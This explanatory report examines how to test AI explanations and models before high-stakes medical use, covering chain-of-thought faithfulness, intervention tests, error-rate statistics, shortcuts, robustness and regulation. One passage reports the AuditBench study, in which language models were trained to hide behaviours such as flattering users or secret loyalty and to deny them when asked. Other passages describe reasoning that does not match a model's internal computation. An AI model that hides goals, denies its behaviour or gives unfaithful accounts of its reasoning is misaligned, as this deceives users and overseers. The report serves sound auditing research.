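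Retraining alone could change the result. In three runs that rewarded only correct decisions and differed only in their random starting conditions, the advantage of real reasoning over filler was 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points. A developer who tested only one of these models could have reported that reasoning helped or that it hurt, depending on the model.

### Intervening on the internals

Researchers test claims about a model's internals by suppressing or strengthening a component, such as the age component described earlier, and checking whether the output changes as the claim predicts.

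Internal activity can track something without controlling it, as with the component that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Jia and Mu trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict from Gemma's internal activity whether the model would follow a planted error. The best version was right 86.2% of the time. They then tried to change what the model did with the error by pushing its activity along the direction that a probe of this kind had identified. This had no more effect than pushing in random directions. When they used eight directions at once and the strongest push, they changed 14 of the 57 cases in which the model had followed the error, so the probe had mostly not found the cause.

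The best-known example of a model's explanation differing from its internal computation comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The explanation is clear and arithmetically correct, but it doesn't match what the researchers found inside the model. The model had probably learned to describe addition from people's explanations and learned to do it separately during training.

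Tracing of this kind takes so much work that, as Jia and Mu note, researchers can apply it only to individual examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, published a test in September that covers more cases. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites a model's dense internal activity as a much shorter list of active features, which they treat as concepts. The test has four steps:

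1. The model answers a question directly, and the researchers list the concepts active at that moment.
2. It answers the same question after written reasoning, and they list the active concepts again.
3. They find the concepts that appear on both lists.
4. They remove the shared concepts from the direct run and measure how far the probability of its answer falls.

effect = probability of the answer with the run intact − probability with the shared concepts removed

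Across five small models and four sets of questions, removing shared concepts usually lowered the probability a good deal. Removing the same number of other active concepts, chosen at random, had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the size of the disturbance. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

Overlap between the two lists predicted the effect poorly. When overlap was above the median, the effect was above the median 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Two runs can share many concepts that contribute little to the answer.

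A large effect shows only that the model's direct answer depends on concepts that are also active after it has reasoned. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence of faithful reasoning, but the written reasoning need not mention those concepts. In an example about Chinese folk art, some of the concepts that mattered did not appear in the text. The test also covers only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it leaves out cases in which reasoning changed the answer.

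### How interventions mislead

An intervention can push a model into a state that it never enters in normal use. Binder and colleagues pointed out that scrambling an image network's weights creates an implausible model, and that covering parts of a picture creates an implausible picture. If researchers suppress a component and the doctor's model then misdiagnoses patients of every age, they may have found the component for age, or they may have just damaged the model. A prediction that only older patients' diagnoses will change is much less likely to come true by accident.

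Even a precise prediction can come true for the wrong reason. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed that replacing part of a model's internal activity can produce the expected output by activating a normally dormant pathway. Researchers who relied on such a test would learn how to control the answer, but not how the model usually reaches it.

Interpretations can also fail when the data change. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual components of BERT, an early language model. A component's sentences could share an obvious theme in one collection of text, which seemed to reveal the concept it represented, but suggest a different theme in another collection. Someone who looked at only one collection would have had no sign that their convincing explanation was incomplete.

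### When the measures disagree

Different tests often lead to different conclusions about the same method or model. Guided Backprop failed the scrambling test. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions each map marked as important and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backprop clearly beat several methods that had done better on the scrambling test.

Something similar happened with Llama-3.1-8B. Jia and Mu found that it ignored planted errors in 79.7% of cases on school maths problems, so its reasoning there looked largely decorative. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested the same model on problems from the same collection and found that it relied heavily on its reasoning. They measured how far the right answer was ahead of the best wrong one in the model's internal scores, then how much of that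 lead disappeared after they corrupted a step:

loss = (lead with intact reasoning − lead with corrupted reasoning) ÷ size of the lead with intact reasoning × 100

Llama's loss was above 96%. Both results may be right. Jia and Mu let the model continue after the error, so it could work out the correct answer again. Ye and colleagues deleted everything after the corrupted step and measured the answer at once. Their comparison therefore combines the effect of the error with the effect of losing the remaining steps, and the missing steps could account for much of the loss.

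The studies also disagree about which steps matter most. Ye and colleagues found that steps had the most influence 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning, and that later steps contributed little. In Jia and Mu's experiment, errors a quarter of the way through led to wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors three-quarters of the way through. An early error can affect more steps if the model is allowed to continue.

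A measure can give a result that is hard to interpret. On a set of logic problems that Gemma solved 99% of the time, its loss was −52.5%, which means it favoured the right answer more strongly after the researchers damaged its reasoning. Ye and colleagues conclude that the reasoning distracted the model from an answer it already had. Another possible explanation is that the shorter text helped.

Sun argues that no single measure is likely to be sufficient for every task. A developer could run several tests and publish only the most flattering result. A claim that a model's reasoning is "faithful" therefore means little without the name of the test, the kind of edit and the questions used.

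### What a passed test allows one to say

Each test supports a specific statement about the model. For the doctor's system, the statements might look like this:

| Result | What it supports | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The heatmap changes when researchers scramble the weights | The map depends on what the network learned | The map marks the wrong part of the scan |
| Changing "68" to "38" in the trace changes the diagnosis, and a harmless edit of the same length does not | The answer depended on that step for this patient | The trace leaves out something else that mattered |
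| Suppressing the supposed age component changes diagnoses for older patients only | The component can affect those diagnoses in the predicted way | The model normally uses a different pathway |

A failed test also needs careful interpretation. If editing the man's age in the trace doesn't change the diagnosis, the model may not have used the trace, or it may have used the correct age from the record instead.

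*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) proposes a formal way to limit such claims. Researchers could interpret a model's neurons with a given set of prompts only after running nine checks on that model and those prompts. Two checks test whether the arithmetic or random sampling alone could have produced the result, and these determine whether the interpretation can go ahead. The other seven measure how much the interpretation depends on details such as the number and length of the prompts, and researchers would report these dependencies as restrictions on its use. They would have to repeat all nine checks for a new model or set of prompts. By that standard, a hospital whose supplier updates its model should treat the explanations as untested until someone repeats the checks.

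## What test sets and robustness checks add

Suppose a vendor shows the doctor ten patients its model diagnosed correctly, each with a clear explanation that has passed faithfulness tests. She has good evidence about how the model reached those ten answers, but she knows very little about how often it is wrong, and better explanations of the same ten cases would not help her find out.

### How much a run of correct answers shows

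If a model is wrong about a share p of patients, the chance that it is right about n randomly chosen patients in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A perfect run therefore counts against high error rates, which would make it unlikely. At 95% confidence, the highest error rate still in play is the one that gives a perfect run a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 cases, this is close to 3 ÷ n.

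| Random cases, all correct | The error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that nobody chose the cases for their results. A vendor whose model is wrong 40% of the time can find ten correct diagnoses by looking through only about 17 patients, so hand-picked cases don't support such a bound, however many there are.

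The cases also have to be independent. If each patient contributes m records, and the model's errors on them have a correlation of ρ, then n records count as only n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With three records per patient and a correlation of 0.5, 300 correct answers count as 150, and the bound doubles to 2%.

### What a test report should contain

A test set of cases kept out of training can supply the numbers the doctor needs, but a single accuracy figure leaves most of them out. The first thing to add is an interval for the true error rate. A model that makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases and one that makes 100 in 1,000 are both "90% accurate", but the first model's true error rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%, and the second's from about 8% to 12%.

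The report should also separate false alarms from misses. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, did this for a model that hundreds of American hospitals use. Its developer, Epic Systems, sells software for medical records. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. The study covered 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, and the researchers set the alert level in each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, their rates imply roughly these results for every 1,000 patients:

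| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 25 | 163 |
| No alert | 16 | 796 |

The model classifies 82% of these patients correctly. A program that never raised an alert would classify 96% correctly, because sepsis is rare, but it would miss every case. In the table, the model catches 25 cases, but only 13% of its alerts are correct, compared with 20% to 26% in the other three health systems.

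Results by subgroup can reveal a failure that the average hides. If a model is right for 77% of a group that makes up a tenth of patients and for 97% of the other patients, its overall accuracy is still 95%. Wong and colleagues compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found that performance followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major exceptions. Such comparisons need large test sets. If only 30 of 300 cases come from a group, a model could make no errors on those 30 and still have an error rate of nearly 10% for that group.

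Finally, the report should compare stated probabilities with outcomes. About a fifth of the patients the model gives a 20% risk should turn out to have the disease. A ranking score, like the one used for the pneumonia models, can't detect a failure here, because halving every probability leaves the ranking unchanged. This comparison isn't enough on its own either, because a model could pass it by giving every patient the average risk.

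This may be the most useful item in the report for a doctor deciding which outputs to doubt, but it may hold only where it was measured. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert level of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. A score of 30 would therefore trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Each health system had adjusted the model to its own past patients, so the two versions were not identical.

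### How people respond to accuracy figures

People pay attention to reported accuracy. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to use a model to help them predict the results of speed dates. Some heard nothing about the model's accuracy on earlier cases, and others heard that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. The model made the same predictions for every group, but people followed them more often when the stated accuracy was 90% or 95%.

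After 20 predictions, participants learned that the model had got 80% of them right. On the next 20, the model's stated accuracy still affected how often people switched to its answer, but much less. It accounted for 1.4% of the variation, down from about 6%. It seems sensible that the stated accuracy still mattered, because 16 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so they don't rule out a claim of 60% or 90%.

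People responded less sensibly when the model's stated accuracy clashed with the accuracy they saw. In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. After the 55% result, whether people had been told the model was 60% or 90% accurate made no detectable difference. Those told 90% had good reason to ignore that figure, because a model that accurate would do so badly less than once in 10,000 runs. A model that is 60% accurate would get all 20 cases right even more rarely, but after the perfect result, people told 60% still followed the model less than people told 90%.

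A third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied the accuracy people observed in the first 20 cases and then gave everyone the same predictions. The observed accuracy strongly affected how often they followed the model. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) later used the same task and added the model's confidence in each prediction. Confidence changed how likely people thought a prediction was to be right but did not reliably change whether they followed it. Observed accuracy did reliably change whether they followed it, and Rechkemmer and Yin warn that people relied on it too heavily given how few cases it came from.

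None of the participants had much at stake. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no difference in the first experiment, but Yin and colleagues caution that doctors making life-or-death decisions might behave differently.

### When the test measures the wrong thing

Results from a large test set, even with narrow intervals, may not show what a particular hospital needs to know. Epic reported that the first version of its sepsis model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 for ranking patients, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found a score of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and that Epic disputed the study.

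Much of the gap came from what each side counted as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little clinical use. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input. A model can do well on a test like Epic's by recognising patients whose doctors are already treating them and don't need an alert.

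External validation (testing a model on patients from somewhere other than where its developer built and tested it) can support the developer's own results. Wong and colleagues found that the second version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. On the same patients, the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84. But one good result does not establish how well a model will do elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version across earlier external studies, so in at least one place it did worse than chance.

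The results also depend on the time window researchers use. In Michigan, staff using the second version would have to check about 8 high scores to find one patient who developed sepsis at any point in the stay, but 69 to find one who developed it within four hours. A nurse deciding whether to hurry to a bedside needs the second figure. The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. It was not designed to test whether the alerts saved lives.

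### Shortcuts

A model may also reach the right answers through a pattern that won't hold elsewhere. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) mention a network that Badgeley and colleagues studied in 2019. It was supposed to detect hip fractures on X-rays, but it relied on which scanner had taken the picture. A hospital might, for instance, have a scanner in its emergency department, where more patients have broken bones. That scanner would then also predict fractures in test pictures from the same hospital. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee make a similar charge in the title of a 2020 paper, that AI for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays "selects shortcuts over signal".

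Some shortcuts improve a model's test score because they carry real information. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor may know things about the patient that the picture doesn't show, so a model with the best possible score would have to use the marks. But it would lose that information if it were used before a doctor had examined the patient, which is when a screening tool would be most useful.

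### Models with equal scores

D'Amour and colleagues were more concerned that the data may allow a model to use a shortcut without requiring it to, so that whether it does can depend on chance. They trained 50 copies of a network that recognises objects in photographs, using the same data and method each time and changing only the random numbers used in training.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy of the 50 copies | Standard deviation between copies |
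|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Blurred by motion | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies scored almost the same on the standard test. Their scores on pixelated pictures differed about 24 times as much, and a copy's standard score did little to predict its score on those pictures. These were the most severe distortions available, so accuracy fell more than most users would see. The differences between copies matter more than the size of the fall, because anyone who chose a copy by its standard score would have been choosing almost at random for performance on pixelated pictures.

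Medical models showed the same problem, though the evidence is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on pictures from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' scores varied more on these pictures than on the standard test. In one pair of copies, the stated probabilities matched outcomes almost equally well for four familiar cameras, but for the new camera one copy's probabilities matched clearly better than the other's. Only 287 pictures came from the new camera. For a skin disease model, most of the extra variation between skin types could have been chance.

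If a hospital accepts an updated model because it was built from the same data with the same method and has the same test score as the old one, the new model could still behave differently on the hospital's equipment.

### Checks that match the failures

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of check for problems that a standard test set can't reveal. One compares results between groups, another changes the conditions of the whole test, and another changes one detail of a single input. Together with external validation, they cover the failures above:

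| Failure | Check | For the doctor's model |
|---|---|---|
| The test used the wrong outcome | Validate on local patients, with an outcome the hospital cares about | Count only diagnoses the model made before a doctor had acted |
| The average hides a weak group | Report each group separately | Compare error rates for women and men, and for each clinic |
| The model uses a shortcut | Change only the suspected shortcut | Swap the clinic's name in the record and see whether the diagnosis changes |
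| Copies with equal scores differ in use | Test under new conditions, and repeat for each new version | Try records from a clinic with different equipment |

These checks work only for problems somebody has thought of. The doctor can easily swap the clinic's name, but must first suspect that it matters. Testing at another hospital would also have missed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data if that hospital treated asthmatic patients the same way. An explanation would be valuable here if it could reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected.

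### Whether explanations reveal unsuspected shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues built models with known shortcuts to find out. In one task, a network judged the age of bones on X-rays of hands, and the researchers added a hospital tag to every training picture of a child who had not reached puberty. In other versions, the shortcut was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They confirmed that a model used its shortcut by adding it to pictures that lacked it:

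shortcut score = pictures that switch to the shortcut's label when it is added ÷ pictures tested

Models above 0.85 counted as defective, and models below 0.1 on every shortcut counted as sound.

When a picture contained the tag, heatmaps from a defective model highlighted it. But they also tended to highlight the tag for a sound model that did not use it, so a user would have raised false alarms. The methods performed poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew what to look for.

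A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from defective and sound models on such pictures, and concluded that the difference would not alert anyone. Their figures are less clear, because for three of the four heatmap methods the similarity on hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39. That is weak by their own guide, so the maps did differ. But a user with one model has no sound version to compare it with, and wouldn't know what the difference meant. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) scores explanations differently and concludes, more optimistically, that some may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts.

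The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answer, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
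|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the defective model. Heatmaps and concept scores may have made them slightly warier, since the median fell from 4 to 3. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected it. To get a concept score, a person names a concept, such as "hospital tag", and measures how much the model depends on it. But someone who can name the tag can also paste it onto some pictures and count how many answers change, as the researchers did, without using an explanation.

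The snow in the husky study was visible and easy to recognise as irrelevant. Explanations may reveal a shortcut like that but not a less obvious one, such as a blurred background.

### Finding planted flaws by questioning the model

Software can test a model far more thoroughly than a person with a slider can. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, by enough to turn a 50% risk into 27%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. GPT-6 Astra then examined each model three times. It could submit any patient data and see the predictions, but nobody told it that there were planted flaws.

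GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A short program that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, but they knew what kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed the check they had set in advance. Most of those described real irregularities that were too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something they could not find in the model.

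Liu and Yang also asked it to list surprising medical relationships in the eight unflawed models. It listed 601, and only 11% held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs. A correct description of a model can still be wrong about medicine, as Afroogh and colleagues argued.

Access to the weights barely improved GPT-6 Astra's descriptions of the models. That comparison covered only two networks, and neither had a planted flaw, so it can't show whether access to the weights helps to find one.

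For a more direct comparison, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent used only ordinary conversation, one of the ten guesses was right 35.5% of the time. The most helpful tool, a program that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

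Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse than that. On the models that were easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made little difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. One tool, which pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, reduced success to 22.3%. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to use good evidence from its tools, so a better investigator might learn more from the internals.

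*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) suggests why reading a model's internals can reveal less than hoped. When the researchers asked models directly about a secret, reading the internals worked better than reading the replies alone but not as well as other methods. A model could refuse to answer without using the secret, so the internals often contained no trace of it.

Comparisons like these can also make interpretability tools look more useful than they are if the questioning is poor. *Pando* (2026) points this out and designs its tests to separate real gains from looking inside a model from apparent gains that only reflect poor questioning. So far, good questioning has matched or beaten interpretability tools at finding planted flaws. However, the researchers chose those flaws and made sure they affected the models' behaviour. A natural flaw that appears only in rare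 conditions could be harder to find by asking.

### Stable explanations and robust models

A model is robust if its answers stay the same when inputs change in ways that shouldn't matter, such as a typing error in a patient's record. An explanation is stable if it stays the same under those changes. A model can keep its answer while its stated reason changes, but people can easily take robustness as evidence of stability, or the reverse.

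Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, measured both in six language models that sorted news stories by topic and film reviews by whether they were positive. To explain a label, the researchers removed one word at a time:

importance of a word = probability of the label with the full text − probability with that word removed

They then added typos, dropped or shuffled words, or replaced some with synonyms, and checked whether the most important word stayed the same. BERT and RoBERTa are much smaller than the two Llama models.

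| Model | Kept its label | Most important word changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.2% | 47.5% |
| RoBERTa | 100% | 46.5% |
| Llama 8B | 96.3% | 15.0% |
| Llama 70B | 98.5% | 8.3% |

The smaller models almost never changed their answers, but their top reason changed nearly half the time. Zhang and colleagues at Workday, a business software company, report that auditors objected when correcting a typo changed the reason given for flagging a record as risky.

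Some of these changes may mean little. If a model is almost certain of its label, removing any one word hardly matters, so a tiny difference decides which word ranks first. Dropping words from the text can also remove the most important word itself. But the top five words overlapped less in the smaller models too, so near-ties for first place can't be the whole explanation.

Zhang and colleagues recommend larger models where auditors need consistent reasons, but they warn that a stable explanation can be "stably misleading". If the doctor's model attached "the patient's age determined the prediction" to every output, the explanation would be perfectly stable, but wrong for patients whose chest pain had determined the prediction. Guided Backprop's heatmaps changed little even after researchers scrambled the network they were supposed to explain. Sometimes a faithful explanation has to be unstable.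 If a typing error makthe model rely on blood pressure instead of age, the explanation should change too.

Stability is also hard to measure. In *Meta-evaluating Stability Measures*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested two common measures of how much an explanation changes when the input is altered slightly. One calculates the average change and the other the largest. Both gave perfect scores to explanations from a simple model whose true reasons the researchers knew. But when the researchers replaced those explanations with random noise, neither measure identified the noise as unstable. A hospital that receives a good stability score should ask what score random explanations would get.

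## What to require before high-stakes use

A hospital considering buying the heart disease model has to decide which tests to require. Regulations settle part of that question. Most call for evidence of performance and some call for an explanation, but almost none require anyone to show that the explanation is faithful.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and AI in products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

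A model already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities, in which case it must comply by August 2030. A private hospital could therefore use the doctor's model for years without the evidence the Act requires, although separate rules for medical devices would still apply.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. The maker must state the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the hospital to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also cover performance for specific groups "when appropriate" and, "where applicable", any features that help to explain the output. Neither article requires the maker to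 test whether an explanation is faithful.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that this oversight is meant to reduce risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. But a doctor who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong diagnosis, and the article doesn't require a trial to measure how often that happens.

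Article 86 also lets people demand an explanation if they believe that a decision based on an Annex III system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article does not require these explanations to be faithful to the model. The doctor's patients do not have this right if the model is high-risk only because it is a medical device, since that places it under Annex I. The postponement covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not Article 86 itself, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

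In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many diagnostic models as medical devices. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that makers test performance on data not used in training, report results for subgroups and plan how to monitor the device in use. Older FDA guidance on software that marks suspicious areas on scans recommends studies of how well doctors read scans with and without the software. These studies are similar to the user trials described earlier.

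US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from being treated as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. This condition is closer to Fok's idea of verifiability than to faithfulness, because a doctor who can check a recommendation against a published guideline doesn't need to know how the software produced it.

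Bank supervisors describe testing in more detail. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US agencies, describes tests on data from outside the training sample and from later periods, comparison of outputs with real outcomes, and continued monitoring. It also recommends "effective challenge", or criticism from experts with enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get a model changed. Interpretability measures are only one option for checking a model's design, along with comparison to other models. But the guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover a chatbot that explains loan decisions.

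The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the clearest official call for faithfulness. Its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) includes the principle that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the system's process. NIST treats the accuracy of the explanation as separate from the accuracy of the output. The principles are voluntary and set no pass mark.

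| Rule | Performance evidence | An explanation | Proof that the explanation is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: accuracy and robustness | Yes, with no minimum | No | No |
| EU: instructions for use | Yes, for groups when appropriate | Where applicable | No |
| EU: human oversight | No | Overseers must be able to interpret the output | No |
| EU: right to an explanation | No | Yes | No |
| FDA: AI-enabled devices | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
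| US law: exempt decision support | No | Yes, a basis that doctors can review | No |
| US bank supervisors | Yes | Optional | No |
| NIST principles | No | Yes | Faithfulness, but no particular proof |

### What researchers propose

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* that developers should validate an explanation method for its claimed effect, much as drug makers test a drug for the condition it is supposed to treat. If a vendor claims that its heatmaps help doctors notice wrong diagnoses, it should have evidence that they do. Many researchers have measured plausibility instead. In a review that Jin and colleagues cite, covering explanation methods proposed between 2014 and 2020, 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation used plausibility, making it the most common of twelve criteria.

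They also prove that if explanations are equally plausible for right and wrong answers, a person using the model can't do better than both the model alone and the person alone. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it is easy to work out what doctors need to do to beat the model. Let A be the model's accuracy, r the share of its right answers that doctors accept, and w the share of its wrong answers that they accept:

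doctors' accuracy with the model = A × r + (1 − A) × (1 − w)

This is higher than A only if

(1 − A) × (1 − w) > A × (1 − r)

The errors doctors catch must outnumber the right answers they reject. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and doctors reject 5% of its right answers. They lose 4.5 correct diagnoses per 100 patients, so they must catch more than 45% of the model's errors to be more accurate than the model alone.

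Explanations can help with this if they look less plausible when the answer is wrong. In earlier work on grading brain tumours from scans, Jin and colleagues studied 16 explanation methods and found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between how plausible the explanations were and how good the model's decisions were.

Using an explanation to choose a treatment requires stronger evidence. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, set three conditions:

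1. Sufficiently different kinds of model agree on which factors matter.
2. It is possible to change those factors, and doing so changes the model's output.
3. The changed outputs agree with what happens in the real world.

Researchers tested explanations of models built on data from Australian hospitals. One set of models predicted which adults on a ward would deteriorate within eight hours, and another predicted which children would return to hospital within 30 days. When the predictions were correct, the explanations agreed on the most important factor for 84% of the adults and 55% of the children. They agreed on the top two factors for only 20% of the adults and fewer than 1% of the children.

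For the adults, the hospital's system had recorded which measurement set off the alarm. The top factor in the explanation matched that measurement in 48% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and method. Excluding explanations that ranked an administrative detail such as length of stay first raised the match rate to between 75% and 80%, but a nurse would have received those explanations too. These figures suggest how often a nurse who acted on the explanation would have been attending to the right problem. They don't measure faithfulness, because a model may really have relied on length of stay.

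The third condition is the hardest to meet. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data could meet the first two, since different kinds of model linked asthma to lower risk, and adding asthma to a patient's record would have lowered the predicted risk. It would not meet the third, because asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia. Showing that a change helps patients will often take a clinical trial.

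*MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) proposes building checks on explanations into development. It divides a project into stages with "quality gates" and lists unfaithful explanations as a risk for developers to address, for instance by scoring the explanations from LIME and SHAP.

### Matching evidence to claims

A vendor may use the same evidence to support several claims about its model. The hospital should assess each claim separately, because good evidence for one can provide almost no support for another.

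| Claim | Evidence to require | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "The model is accurate here" | Full test-set results for local patients, including misses, false alarms and results by group, plus external validation | Sensible explanations of chosen successes |
| "It will stay accurate" | Robustness checks, and monitoring with a rule for when to stop | A high score on one test set |
| "This is why it decided" | Intervention tests whose results the explanation correctly predicts | Experts who agree with the explanation |
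| "Users will catch its errors" | A trial with users that counts acceptance of right and wrong answers separately | Reported trust, overall agreement or a faithfulness score |

The hospital doesn't always need all four. If it never shows or uses the explanations, it doesn't need evidence that they are faithful. If the model acts without a doctor checking each case, the evidence of accuracy has to be much stronger, because no doctor will be there to catch its errors. If doctors will use the explanations to choose treatments, the hospital also needs the evidence that Brankovic and colleagues describe.

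### An evidence file for the heart disease model

Suppose the hospital wants the model to advise doctors about patients with chest pain and plans to display the model's one-sentence explanations. The hospital sets a pass mark for each test before seeing any results. All figures here are invented.

| Claim | Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate here | 1,000 consecutive local patients, 300 with heart disease | At least 85% right and 80% of cases found, at the low end of the 95% intervals | Pass: 90% right (88% to 92%), 88% of cases found (84% to 91%) |
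| Accurate here | 1,000 patients at another hospital | At least 85% right | Pass: 88% |
| Will stay accurate | Swap the clinic's name in 500 records | No more than 1% of diagnoses change | Pass: 0.4% |
| Will stay accurate | Records from new heart-trace machines | At least 85% right | Pass: 87% |
| This is why it decided | Observers predict outputs for 500 changed records | At least 5 points better than with another model's explanations | Pass: 87% correct, against 79% (74% with no explanation) |
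| Users will catch errors | 60 doctors, half of whom see explanations, each judge 10 right and 10 wrong answers | Explanations do not raise acceptance of wrong answers | **Fail:** acceptance rises from 52% to 70% |

The explanations helped observers predict the model, but they also made doctors more likely to accept its mistakes. Because of this failure, the hospital installs the model but hides the explanations from doctors while they make a diagnosis. The explanations passed the intervention test, so the hospital's auditors can still use them to look for faults in the model.

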